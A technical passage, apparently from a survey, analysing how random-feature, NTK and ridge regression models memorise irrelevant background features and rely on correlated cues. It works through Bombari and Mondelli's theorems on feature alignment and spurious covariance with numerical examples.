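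This seems to conflict with benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, characterised when the minimum-norm solution does this. They order the directions in feature space by the variance of the data along them. In the benign case, a few directions have large variance, and a great many others have small variance. The noise then adds to the test error an amount of order

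τ²(k/n + n/N)

where k is the number of strong directions and N the effective number of weak ones, defined as the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. For the total error to be near its minimum, the weak directions must also be weak enough for the model to recover the signal.

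Feature alignment explains why a model can have low test error and still memorise the noise. In this example, the other training examples span the strong directions almost completely, so alignment comes from the weak ones. Two unrelated inputs have an alignment of about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. The 1,000 fitted noise terms therefore add about 1,000 × 0.003² × τ² ≈ 0.01τ² to the error on a fresh input, which matches the n/N term. But if a quarter of the weak directions belong to the background, an input that repeats a training example's background has an alignment of about 0.25 with that example. Overfitting is then benign for the test error, but M stays near 0.25τ².

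This calculation assumes that the features are independent in a way that NTK features are not, and Bartlett, Long and colleagues warn that their theorem does not directly apply to NTK features. The formula for M with label noise does not need independence, only a constant γ. For RF and NTK models with a nonlinear activation, γ stays above zero whenever α does.

A different kernel might avoid the problem. According to *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025), earlier work proved that smooth kernels cannot overfit benignly when the input dimension is fixed, but that kernels with a sharp spike at each training point can. If the spike is narrow enough, an input that shares the training example's background but has a different core feature lies outside it, so the alignment between the two should be small. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and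 Distributions* (2026) extends benign overfitting to interpolating solutions that minimise norms other than the Euclidean one, but the lemma does not apply to those solutions because its derivation relies on orthogonality.

### The lemma and leave-one-out theory

Statisticians have long had a formula for the leave-one-out residual in ordinary least squares with fewer parameters than examples. The fitted values are HG, where H is a projection matrix called the hat matrix. Its entries give the influence of each label on each fitted value. Hoaglin and Welsch, in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, point out that H also simplifies the calculations for removing a data point. The leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − Hᵢᵢ. Lecture notes from Purdue University use the sum of the squares of these residuals to compare models.

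In an interpolating model, every residual is 0 and every Hᵢᵢ is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, extend it to this case by starting from ridge regression and letting the penalty go to zero. With a starting point of zero, the limit is

gᵢ − f₋ᵢ(zᵢ) = (K⁻¹G)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

In the case worked by hand, this is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2, as before. One training run therefore gives the residuals for all n examples. Multiplying the sample covariance between these residuals and the labels by γ estimates M without retraining or a test set. Bachmann and colleagues find that the leave-one-out error tracks the test error of NTK models in a range of settings, including training on random labels.

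The direction u also appears in deletion formulas. *Algebraic and Statistical Properties of the Partially Regularized Ordinary Least Squares Interpolator* (2024) computes the solution that omits example i by projecting out a single direction, which for the minimum-norm solution is u. In the worked case, projecting (0, 1, 1) out of θ = (1, 1, 1) gives back (1, 0, 0). An example can therefore be removed exactly, though not by continued training.

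With a ridge penalty, the model fits only part of the residual. S₁(z₁) is the leave-one-out residual times Hᵢᵢ, which is now below 1, and the alignment changes too. In the worked case with nλ = 1, the share of the residual that reaches the query falls from 0.5 to 0.43. But the penalty also worsens the prediction for the new example, so the leave-one-out residual grows from 2 to 2.5. The output at the query changes by 1.07, slightly more than the change of 1 without a penalty. In this case, regularisation reduces the memorised share of pure label noise but not the total effect of the example.

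Classical learning theory instead uses stability to bound the gap between training and test error. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define several versions, including the average change in loss at a training example and the largest possible change at any input. For kernel ridge regression with labels between 0 and B, they show that the largest change in loss is at most 2κ²B²/(λn), where κ² is the largest value of φ(z)·φ(z). With κ = B = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.002 for λ = 0.1 but 2 for λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ goes to zero. They state that their method does not suit algorithms that only minimise training error.

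For an interpolating model, the average change in squared loss at a training example when it is left out is the leave-one-out error, because the loss is zero when the example is included. A small average change is therefore the same thing as low test error and cannot explain it. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020) shows that, among interpolating solutions, the smallest-norm one minimises a bound on the leave-one-out change. Even this solution can change a lot at particular inputs, and the lemma gives the change at each input rather than the classical average.

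## How strongly each model memorises an irrelevant feature

When a new picture has the same background as a training picture but a different object, a share γ of the training picture's effect on the model carries over to the new one. Bombari and Mondelli (2024) study γ in their two main theorems, one for the RF model and one for the NTK model. Multiplying γ by the covariance between the label and its leave-one-out residual gives M, the measure of memorisation.

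### What the theorems assume and state

Both theorems concern n independent training examples in which the core feature x and the background y are independent of each other and have mean zero. The squared lengths of x and y are (1 − α)D and αD, so α is the background's share of both the input's squared length and its dimensions.

A further condition, Lipschitz concentration, limits how far the input coordinates can vary together. It requires that any function of the input that never changes by more than the input does must stay close to its mean, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, however large D is. Gaussian noise satisfies this, but photographs that differ in overall brightness do not. The sum of the pixel values divided by √D is such a function, and it varies by an amount of order √D when all the pixels brighten together.

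The remaining conditions differ between the models:

| | RF model | NTK model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | p, faster than n log³ n and √D log D | p = kD, faster than n log⁸ n |
| Upper limit on width | p log⁴ p slower than D² | k no faster than D |
| Examples | n far below D² | n above D and far below D² |
| Activation σ | nonlinear, with bounded slope | nonlinear, and σ′ has bounded slope |

ReLU meets the RF condition but not the NTK one, because its derivative jumps at zero. The lower limits on width ensure that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays proportional to p, so the model can fit any labels. All these conditions describe growth rates, so they are little help in judging a model of a given size. For example, log⁸ n is about five million at n = 1,000.

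Under these conditions the alignment between [x̃, y₁] and the training example z₁ approaches a constant. For the NTK model the constant is

γ = α · Σₗ≥₁ μ′ₗ²αˡ / Σₗ≥₁ μ′ₗ²

and for the RF model it satisfies

Σₗ≥₂ μₗ²αˡ / Σₗ≥₁ μₗ² ≤ γ ≤ 1

up to an error that vanishes as the sizes grow. Only the NTK value is exact. For the RF model, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the alignment settles on some constant and that this constant is above zero, but the range they give is wide. With ReLU and α = 0.5 it runs from 0.06 to 1.

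### Deriving the RF bound

The projection P⊥ in the alignment removes whatever the other n − 1 examples span, so calculating γ requires finding which parts of a feature list those examples can reproduce.

1. **Centre the features.** Averaged over the random weights, every neuron's output is μ₀, so every feature list contains the same constant list μ₀(1, …, 1). The average of the other examples' feature lists is this constant list plus fluctuations that become negligible as n and D grow. The constant list is thus almost entirely within their span, P⊥ removes it, and the sums over degrees start at one.
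2. **Separate what the others can span.** The centred features consist of a linear part, μ₁Vz, and a remainder made of degrees two and above. Two unrelated inputs have an overlap q of about 1/√D, so their remainders have a similarity of order q², or 1/D. Squared and added up over n examples, this comes to n/D², which is negligible when n is far below D². Random fluctuations are negligible too when p far exceeds n. Since the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is of order p, no combination of the other examples can reproduce much of the remainder, and P⊥ leaves it almost unchanged.
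3. **Average over the random weights.** The inputs [x̃, y₁] and z₁ have an overlap of about α. By the Hermite identity, the inner product of their remainders, divided by p, approaches Σₗ≥₂ μₗ²αˡ.

The linear part needs separate treatment because it lies in a space of at most D dimensions however wide the network is, and the other examples may span almost none or almost all of that space, depending on n/D and the covariance of the data. Bombari and Mondelli show that the linear part contributes μ₁² times the squared length of P⊥V[0, y₁] to the numerator, where P⊥V[0, y₁] is the portion of the background's linear features that the other examples do not span. This contribution cannot be negative, so they replace it with zero to get a lower bound, which leaves only terms of degree two and higher in the numerator. In the denominator they replace the projected features with the full centred features,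 which are longer, so μ₁² still appears there.

Dropping both projections makes the bound loose. If α = 1, the query is the training example itself and the alignment is 1, but the bound for ReLU is only 0.27.

The lemmas in the proof allow a better estimate when the input coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Let s be the share of an example's linear part, by squared length, that lies outside the span of the others. Then

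γ ≈ (sαμ₁² + Σₗ≥₂ μₗ²αˡ) / (sμ₁² + Σₗ≥₂ μₗ²)

With far fewer examples than dimensions, s is close to 1. With far more, it is close to 0. At α = 0.5 this gives:

| Activation | Proved lower bound | n far below D | n between D and D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| h₁ + h₄ | 0.031 | 0.28 | 0.0625 |
| ReLU | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The last column assumes that n is far from both limits. For ReLU, the estimates are about four to seven times the proved bound. In these estimates, γ falls as an RF model receives more data, because the other examples come to account for the linear part. More data therefore reduces memorisation both by shrinking the residual and by lowering the share of it that carries over.

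### The NTK value and how much data it needs

NTK features have the form z ⊗ σ′(W₀z). Centring σ′ separates out the list μ′₀ z ⊗ (1, …, 1), which is k copies of the input multiplied by a constant. Like the linear part of the RF features, this list lies in a D-dimensional space. For the NTK model, however, Bombari and Mondelli assume that n exceeds D, and they argue that the other examples then span the copies completely. The rest of an example's features is nearly orthogonal to those of all the others, so the projection barely changes it. Averaging over W₀ then gives an equality with no undetermined terms, in which the overlap of the inputs contributes a factor α and the overlap of the derivatives contributes a factor Σₗ≥₁ μ′ₗ²αˡ.

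The condition n > D is too weak for this argument. Reproducing k copies of z from the other examples requires weights ζᵢ for which Σζᵢzᵢ = z. Applying these weights to the examples' feature lists gives μ′₀ times the k copies of z, plus a weighted sum of nonlinear parts whose squared size is proportional to Σζᵢ². When n is far above D, the weights can be spread over many examples, so each is small and the nonlinear sum is negligible. At n = 2D the weights cannot all be that small, so a fixed fraction of the copies stays outside the span. The published proof avoids this difficulty only by equating a sum of products, Σζᵢ(zᵢ ⊗ bᵢ), with a product of sums, (Σζᵢzᵢ) ⊗ (Σbᵢ), where bᵢ is the list of derivatives for example i. These are not equal in general when there is more than one example.

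The closed form is still the right limit for inputs that vary equally in all directions, provided that n/D also grows without bound (or that μ′₀ is zero, in which case there are no copies to span). When n is several times D, a random-matrix calculation for such inputs gives an alignment of about

(γ + αD/n) / (1 + D/n)

With α = 0.5 the values are:

| Derivative σ′ | Limit γ | Alignment at n = 10D |
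|---|---|---|
| h₀ + h₁ | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| h₀ + h₃ | 0.0625 | 0.10 |
| h₀ + h₇ | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Step function (ReLU) | 0.17 | 0.20 |

At α = 0.5, the limit for h₀ + h₁ is γ = α · α = 1/4, because the only nonzero coefficient from degree one up is μ′₁ = 1. For h₀ + h₇, the limit is α · α⁷ = 1/256. The theorem does not cover the step function, but summing its coefficients gives γ = (2α/π) arcsin α, which is 1/6.

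The correction matters most for derivatives of high degree. For h₀ + h₇ at α = 0.5, the correction is smaller than the limit only when n exceeds 128D. A network with 100 neurons has only 100D parameters, so it could not fit that many examples.

### The effects of α and the activation

In the NTK formula, the alignment γ is at most α², because αˡ is at most α for every degree l ≥ 1. A background that makes up a tenth of the input therefore has an alignment of at most 0.01. The noise border on the MNIST pictures makes up 66 per cent of the input, which gives an alignment of 0.44 for h₀ + h₁ and 0.036 for h₀ + h₇. Large patterns also had much stronger effects than small ones in the networks that Yang and colleagues trained, although those networks learned their own features.

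Neither formula gives extra weight to the core feature. The assumptions are the same for x and y, so the NTK alignment formula also applies to an input that repeats a training example's core feature on a new background, with 1 − α in place of α. For the bordered MNIST digits and the derivative h₀ + h₁, this gives an alignment of 0.12. A memorised example therefore affects new pictures with the same border almost four times as strongly as new pictures with the same digit.

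Activations with more weight on high degrees have lower alignment because αˡ shrinks quickly as l grows. This reduces memorisation, but it also weakens useful transfer. Suppose a new picture is a near copy of a training picture, with an overlap of 0.9. By the same calculation, its alignment is 0.81 for h₀ + h₁ and 0.43 for h₀ + h₇. If the training picture was the only example of a rare kind of boat, the model with h₀ + h₇ applies less of what it learned from it to the next boat of that kind. At α = 0.5, it carries over almost nothing to a picture that shares only the boat or only the background.

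The activation can change memorisation without changing ordinary accuracy. When n is far below D², the degrees above one affect predictions on fresh inputs only through their total weight, which acts as a ridge penalty. The activations h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₄ have the same μ₁² and total weight above degree one, so RF models that use them should make nearly the same predictions on fresh inputs and have nearly the same leave-one-out residuals. But when n is between D and D² and α = 0.5, their alignments differ by a factor of four.

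Memorising labels is different from this spread to other inputs. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse random-feature and kernel models trained on data in which a fraction of the labels are random "facts" and the rest follow a linear rule. They ask when one model can both recall the facts and apply the rule to new inputs. All the nonlinear kernels they study can fit every label as the penalty goes to zero. For many kernels, though, the penalty that is best for learning the rule is positive and makes recall worse. Only a much smaller class of kernels achieves both the best error on the rule and perfect recall.

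Farné and colleagues test recall on the training inputs, where the alignment is 1 by definition. Their setting has no background that could reappear elsewhere. By the argument above, such a measure should barely distinguish h₁ + h₂ from h₁ + h₄, although h₁ + h₂ spreads a memorised label to other inputs much more.

### Experiments on noise and on pictures

Bombari and Mondelli test the predictions on binary classification, averaging each result over ten runs. They use spurious accuracy to measure memorisation.

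In the RF experiment on Gaussian data with D = 1,000, the label is the sign of a linear function of the core feature. The background makes up a fraction α of the input, either a quarter or a half, and the activation is either h₁ + h₂ or h₁ + h₄. Test accuracy rises with n and does not depend on α or the activation. Spurious accuracy falls with n and is higher for the larger background and for h₁ + h₂.

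This is the clearest test of γ in the paper. Since the activations have nearly equal residuals, the difference in spurious accuracy between them must come almost entirely from the alignment. Changing α also doesn't change the difficulty of the task, because the model has to find one direction among 1,000 equally variable ones whatever the share of core coordinates. The result also holds for two activations that the theorem excludes, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₄, which are polynomials with unbounded slopes.

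The NTK model has 100 neurons, or 100,000 parameters at D = 1,000. The results follow the same pattern on the same synthetic task when the activation's derivative is h₀ + h₁ or h₀ + h₃. In another experiment, Bombari and Mondelli use ReLU in both models, fix n at 200 and vary α between 0 and 1. As α increases, test accuracy stays flat and spurious accuracy rises steadily. For the NTK model, this experiment falls outside the theorem's range because 200 examples cannot span 1,000 dimensions. The alignment with a new core feature at α = 0.5 should then be about a third, roughly twice the closed-form value.

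The image experiments use two classes at a time from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with added noise borders that make up about 56 per cent of the input for CIFAR-10. With ReLU, the test accuracy of both models again rises and their spurious accuracy falls as n grows. Another experiment compares NTK models with activation derivatives h₀ + h₁ and h₀ + h₇, trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 or cats and ships. The models with h₀ + h₇ memorise less, as the formula predicts.

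These comparisons support the direction of the effect more than its size. A bordered CIFAR-10 picture has 6,912 input values, and two classes contain only 10,000 training pictures, so n never gets far above D. The alignment for h₀ + h₇ should therefore be well above the closed-form value of 0.009. Blanking the core can also change the alignment. For an NTK model with ReLU, α = 0.5 and n far above D, the calculated alignment is 0.25 with a blank core and 0.17 with a new one, because removing the core turns the query's direction towards the background. On real pictures, the activation may also affect how well the model learns the task, so γ may not be the only difference between models.

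### Similar backgrounds and larger data sets

Both theorems assume that the query repeats a training background exactly. In practice the sea behind two boats looks similar but not identical, and Bombari and Mondelli list backgrounds that correlate with a memorised one as an open extension. The NTK calculation suggests that if the new background has a correlation r with the old one, αr should replace α, because the limit depends on the query only through its overlap with the training example. With α = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the alignment would fall from 0.25 to 0.20 for h₀ + h₁ and from 0.004 to 0.002 for h₀ + h₇, so high degrees make memorisation more specific to the exact training background as well as weaker.

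Under this guess, similarity means a coordinate-by-coordinate match. If a noise border reappears shifted by one pixel, its overlap with the original is close to zero, and so is the predicted alignment. A convolutional feature map, which applies the same filters at every position, might still give the two borders similar features. The lemma relating the change at one input to the change at another holds for any fixed feature map, so for convolutional and deep maps only the value of the alignment is still unknown.

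The theorems also cover n only up to about D². Beyond that, the other examples can begin to span the degree-two part of the RF features, as they spanned the linear part once n passed D. If this pattern continues, γ falls in steps as n passes successive powers of D. For ReLU at α = 0.5, it would drop from about 0.22 to about 0.04 once n is far above D², because the third-degree coefficient is zero and the fourth-degree term would then dominate. The number of parameters would also have to grow beyond D², which the proofs do not cover.

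### Deep random features and attention

*Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) applies feature alignment to text by comparing two texts of w words that differ in a single word. The shared words correspond to the background, so α is 1 − 1/w. The paper defines word sensitivity as the largest relative change in a feature list that altering one word can cause. For random features, this sensitivity is at most of order 1/√w. Under conditions on n, p and D like those of the RF theorem, the alignment between the two texts is therefore close to 1 when the text is long.

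The model therefore cannot learn that one word reverses the meaning. Suppose an RF model's outputs for the two texts differ by at most δ, with δ below 2, and the model is then retrained with one of the texts added under the label +1. If the correct label for the other text is −1, the squared error on it is at least (2 − δ)², minus a term of order 1/√w. If the two outputs were equal before retraining, this lower bound is close to 4, the squared error of predicting +1 when the label is −1.

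Adding random layers does not raise word sensitivity much. For L layers, Bombari and Mondelli bound it by a constant times e^(CL)/√w, and in simulations with two, four and eight layers it falls quickly as texts get longer. This makes an alignment near 1 plausible for deep random features too, but the paper proves the alignment result only for a single layer.

Attention layers, which let each word's features depend on a weighted average over all the words, behave differently. With random weights, there is always a change to one word that alters the features by a constant fraction, if the number of words is at most the dimension of each word's vector, up to logarithmic factors. The altered word can receive almost all the attention weight from a fixed share of the other words. Replacing the softmax, which turns similarity scores into attention weights, with ReLU reduces this sensitivity, which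 then appears to fall as the number of words grows.

The paper has no alignment theorem for attention, but it includes experiments on film reviews of 40 or 120 words. Bombari and Mondelli searched for one-word changes that would push the alignment towards −1, so that training the model on one text's label would shift its prediction for the other text towards the opposite label. In some cases the retrained model's error on the altered text came close to zero, even though its outputs for the two texts had barely differed before retraining.

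For attention features, no single γ can describe every change to the unshared part of the input. But these are worst-case changes, and the altered word can be any vector of limited length, even one that matches no real word. A typical replacement might still leave the alignment close to some constant.

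## Cues that correlate with the signal: the exact result for ridge regression

The spurious covariance C measures how much a model relies on a correlated cue, such as the blue behind most boats. It is computed after replacing the core feature with an unrelated object. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate C for ridge regression on the raw inputs, so φ(z) = z and p = D.

They assume Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, split equally between core and cue (α = 1/2). The coordinates have an average variance of 1, and the eigenvalues of Σ stay between fixed positive limits as D grows. The labels are

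g = x·θₓ* + ε

where θₓ* has length 1 and ε is independent noise with mean zero and variance v. The true weight vector θ* = (θₓ*, 0) therefore puts no weight on the background.

A trained linear model with weights (θ̂ₓ, θ̂ᵧ) outputs x̃·θ̂ₓ + y·θ̂ᵧ on the doctored input. The new object x̃ has nothing to do with g, so only the background term counts:

C = θ̂ᵧ·Σᵧₓθₓ*

Here Σᵧₓ is the block of Σ that contains the covariances between cue and core coordinates.

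### Regression without a penalty

With more examples than dimensions and λ = 0, least squares has the unique solution

θ̂ = θ* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀE

where Z is the matrix of training inputs and E the list of label noise. The noise term averages to zero, so the expected value of C is zero however strongly the background correlates with the object. A regression weight measures the effect of one coordinate with the others held fixed, and once x is fixed, y says nothing more about the label.

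On any single training set, C is not exactly zero, but Bombari and Mondelli show that when n grows faster than D, |C| is at most of order log D/√D with high probability.

The result also holds only if the core feature is measured without error. Suppose one core coordinate and one cue each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the camera adds noise of variance 0.2 to the core. Even with unlimited data, least squares then puts a weight of 0.64 on the noisy core and 0.29 on the cue, because the cue provides a second reading of the signal. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes more generally how models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

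### The formula with a penalty

For λ > 0 and n proportional to D, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C settles on

C = θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ Pᵧ Σ θ*

where Pᵧ keeps the background coordinates of a vector and sets the core coordinates to zero. The number τ, which stood for the size of the label noise earlier, is from here on an adjusted penalty. It is the unique positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ)

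The trace on the right is the sum of s/(s + τ) over the eigenvalues s of Σ. Each direction with variance far above τ adds nearly 1 and each with variance far below τ adds nearly 0, so the trace is roughly the number of directions that the model fits. If the trace equals m, then τ = λ/(1 − m/n), which is close to λ when there are very many examples and larger when there are fewer.

The proof relies on Han and Xu's *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (2023), which shows that regression on a random sample behaves like a simpler problem with an effective noise level and an effective penalty. In that simpler problem the weights average

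θ̄ = (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ*

and inserting θ̄ into the expression for C gives the formula. Bombari and Mondelli also extend the result to non-Gaussian inputs that are linear mixtures of independent variables, for all but a negligible share of the possible vectors θ*.

Unpenalised regression with unlimited data would give the same θ̄ if every input coordinate had extra independent noise of variance τ. So the penalty acts like the blurred camera, except that it blurs the cue as well as the core.

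Shrinkage favours the cue because moving some weight onto it reduces the squared length of the weights. For example, with one core coordinate x and one cue y, each with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8 between them, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) reduces their squared length from 1 to 0.82. The output changes by 0.1(y − x), which has a variance of only 0.004 because y is usually close to x. A small penalty is therefore enough to make the new weights better overall.

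Some people choose ridge regression because it spreads weight over correlated inputs. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) uses it to weight benchmark tasks because it gives correlated tasks moderate weights, whereas ordinary least squares can produce huge weights that cancel each other. Spreading the weight does no harm when all the correlated inputs are legitimate predictors.

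### A worked example

Let the core and the cue each have identity covariance, and let each core coordinate have correlation ρ with its counterpart in the cue:

Σ = [ I, ρI ; ρI, I ]

Every pair of coordinates then behaves in the same way, so the calculation reduces to a 2 × 2 matrix. The mean weights are multiples of θₓ*:

core: (1 + τ − ρ²) / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

cue: ρτ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

Multiplying the cue weight by ρ, its covariance with the signal, gives

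C = ρ²τ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

The derivative of C with respect to τ has the same sign as 1 − ρ² − τ². Reliance on the cue therefore peaks at τ = √(1 − ρ²), where C = (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/2. C stays below one half even for a cue that almost duplicates the signal.

For ρ = 0.8 the peak is at τ = 0.6. To convert τ to λ, let D = 800 and n = 2,000. Σ has 400 eigenvalues of 1.8 and 400 of 0.2, so the trace is 400 × (1.8/2.4 + 0.2/0.8) = 400, and λ = 0.6 × (1 − 400/2,000) = 0.48. Other penalties give:

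| λ | τ | Core weight | Cue weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.77 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 9.66 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Ridge regression moves weight from core to cue because it shrinks the weights by different amounts along the two eigenvectors. The sum of core and cue has the large eigenvalue, and their difference has the small one. The true weights (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). At τ = 0.6, ridge regression keeps three quarters of the sum component but only one quarter of the difference component, which leaves (0.5, 0.25). The difference is the only direction that distinguishes core from cue, and the data vary so little along it that the penalty removes most of the weight there.

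C falls again at large penalties because all the weights shrink. However, the ratio of the cue weight to the core weight keeps rising with λ, from 0.23 at λ = 0.10 to 0.5 at λ = 0.48 and 0.77 at λ = 9.66, and it approaches ρ. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, which does not depend on the overall scale, so a small C at a heavy penalty does not mean that the classifier ignores the background.

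In this example, C is usually close to its expected value of zero at λ = 0. With v = 0.25, its standard deviation across training sets is about 0.02, a tenth of the peak.

With fewer examples than dimensions, however, τ stays positive as λ shrinks to zero, approaching the value where the trace equals n. If n = 400 in the example, this value is 0.6, so the minimum-norm solution has the maximum reliance of 0.2 without any explicit penalty. Random-feature models also behave like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when λ = 0.

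### Three bounds on C

For a general Σ the formula is hard to read, so Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper bounds on |C|. They use the Schur complement of Σ with respect to the core feature:

S = Σᵧᵧ − ΣᵧₓΣₓₓ⁻¹Σₓᵧ

For Gaussian data, S is the covariance of the background once the object is known. If a digit and its colour are both coded as ±1 and have correlation ρ, then S = 1 − ρ². It is zero when the digit determines the colour and 1 when the two are independent. With λmax and λmin for the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix, the bounds are:

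- **Correlation:** |C| ≤ ‖Σᵧₓ‖, the largest singular value of the covariance between cue and core. If the two are uncorrelated, C is zero.
- **Heavy penalty:** |C| ≤ λmax(Σ)²/τ. This goes to zero as the penalty grows, because the output itself shrinks.
- **Light penalty:** |C| ≤ τ · sd(x·θₓ*) · (λmax(Σᵧᵧ) − λmin(S)) / (λmin(S)·√λmin(Σₓₓ)). When n exceeds D, this goes to zero with λ, in agreement with the result for unpenalised regression.

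The three bounds are loose at the peak of the worked example, where C = 0.2 and the bounds are 0.8, 5.4 and 1.07. But the light-penalty bound is exact to first order for small τ, because the bound and C both grow as τρ²/(1 − ρ²).

The light-penalty bound depends on both properties that Bombari and Mondelli consider important in a cue. It rises as λmin(S) falls, which happens when the core determines the cue more closely, and as λmax(Σᵧᵧ) grows, which they interpret as the cue being simpler.

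Because λmin(S) describes only the most predictable combination of background coordinates, it can be misleading for photographs. Neighbouring pixels are nearly alike, so a background pixel just outside the object's border is almost a copy of one just inside it. That alone brings λmin(S) close to zero and makes the bound very large, even if neither pixel is related to the label.

### Is a high-variance cue a simple one?

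When a sea is uniformly blue, its pixels change together from picture to picture. If 100 pixels each have variance 1 and move in unison, all their variance lies in a single direction, so the top eigenvalue of Σᵧᵧ is 100, compared with 1 if they vary independently. Bombari and Mondelli call a uniform background easy in this sense, though in their lay summary they claim only to "attempt to formalize" the idea.

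Increasing the cue's variance increases reliance on it even when the correlation stays the same. In the worked example with τ fixed at 0.6, doubling the cue quadruples its variance and raises C from 0.2 to 0.32, while halving it lowers C to 0.08. A larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output, so the penalty on using it is lower. The measure therefore also depends on units, and doubling the contrast of the background makes it "simpler" without changing its pattern.

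Bombari and Mondelli test the role of λmax(Σᵧᵧ) on Gaussian data with D = 800, n = 2,000, λ = 1 and noise variance 0.25, averaging over ten trials. The core has identity covariance, and the label depends only on its first coordinate. The first cue coordinate has variance λmax(Σᵧᵧ), and the others share the rest of the variance equally. The covariance between core and cue is Σₓᵧ = (Σᵧᵧ − bI)^½, which keeps the Schur complement at bI, with b = 0.5 by default.

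In the simulations, C rises with λmax(Σᵧᵧ). For this design, the formula gives about 0.33 when the top eigenvalue is 2 and 0.75 when it is 10. In a companion experiment with the top eigenvalue fixed at 2, C falls as b increases. The formula gives about 0.48 for b near zero and 0.25 for b = 0.8.

Two aspects of the design make variance look more important than it is. First, keeping S fixed while the cue's variance grows also strengthens the correlation between the first core coordinate and the first cue coordinate, from 0.87 at a variance of 2 to 0.97 at 10. Second, the label depends on the core coordinate whose counterpart in the cue has the large variance. If the label depended on the second core coordinate instead, C would stay between about 0.13 and 0.14 as the top eigenvalue rose from 2 to 15. A background's brightness can vary enormously and still get no weight if it is unrelated to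 the object.

They also test the idea on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, with λ = 1. They treat the central 22 × 22 square of each 32 × 32 image as the core and the rest as background. To "whiten" the background, they add white noise to it and clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1. To measure C, they shuffle the central squares across backgrounds. As they add more noise, the top direction's share of the background's variance falls, and so does C.

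This agrees with the theory, but noise also makes the cue less predictive, in addition to flattening the spectrum. In the worked example, adding noise of variance 1 to every cue coordinate with τ held at 0.6 cuts C from 0.20 to 0.11, even though the top eigenvalue doubles and its share of the cue's variance stays the same. The CIFAR-10 result could therefore reflect a less predictive background as much as a less simple one.

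Other researchers define simplicity by the function a model has to compute. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) measures it by the lowest polynomial degree that can describe the boundary between the classes. In its experiments, models of fixed capacity relied more on spurious features as the real task became harder, but when the task was easy, even a strong dependence between the features did not make models rely on the spurious ones. In ridge regression every feature enters linearly, so polynomial degree cannot distinguish one cue from another, which leaves variance as the measure of simplicity.

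The two definitions agree in some cases. *Neural Redshift* (2024) placed a uniform band of colour beside each handwritten digit and trained two-layer networks on labels that followed both the digit and the colour. Networks biased towards low-complexity functions relied on the colour, which is both a simple function of the pixels and a direction of high variance. The definitions disagree about a faint mark in one corner, which is simple to describe but has little variance. They also disagree about a cue defined by whether two bright pixels agree, which has high variance but is harder to describe. Linear regression cannot use this last cue at all.

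*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a cue's predictivity from its availability, meaning how readily a model picks it up. It finds that nonlinear models are more biased towards available cues than linear ones, and that depth strengthens this bias. Variance is a reasonable measure of availability for ridge regression, and gradient descent also learns high-variance directions first. A linear analysis cannot show how much of the nonlinear bias it explains.

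Low-variance directions can cause a different problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses linear probes, which are regressions that predict a property from a network's internal activations. A direction that is uncorrelated with the property in the population may still correlate slightly with it in the sample. Unpenalised regression divides this accidental covariance by the direction's variance, so a direction that hardly varies can receive a very large weight. Ridge regression prevents this by adding the penalty to the divisor.

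C excludes such weights because it includes only directions that covary with the label in the population. With label noise of variance 0.25 and 1,200 more examples than dimensions, the accidental weight on an independent direction of variance 0.0001 is typically about 1.4. This weight contributes only about 0.014 to the output on ordinary inputs, but it matters if someone deliberately moves the activations along that direction. A penalty thus protects against accidental weights on low-variance directions, but increases reliance on high-variance cues that correlate with the signal.

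### The trade-off with ordinary test loss

If a penalty makes a model lean on the background, one might choose λ = 0 whenever there is enough data. The cost is a higher ordinary test loss, measured on inputs from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli show that this loss settles on

L = (v + τ²‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ^½θ*‖²) / (1 − tr((Σ + τI)⁻²Σ²)/n)

The numerator is the label noise plus the error that the mean weights θ̄ would make. Dividing by the denominator, which is below 1, accounts for the variation of the weights between training sets. A penalty increases the error of the mean weights but reduces this variation. For small τ, the error grows as τ² while the variation falls linearly in τ, so a small penalty always lowers the loss when n exceeds D.

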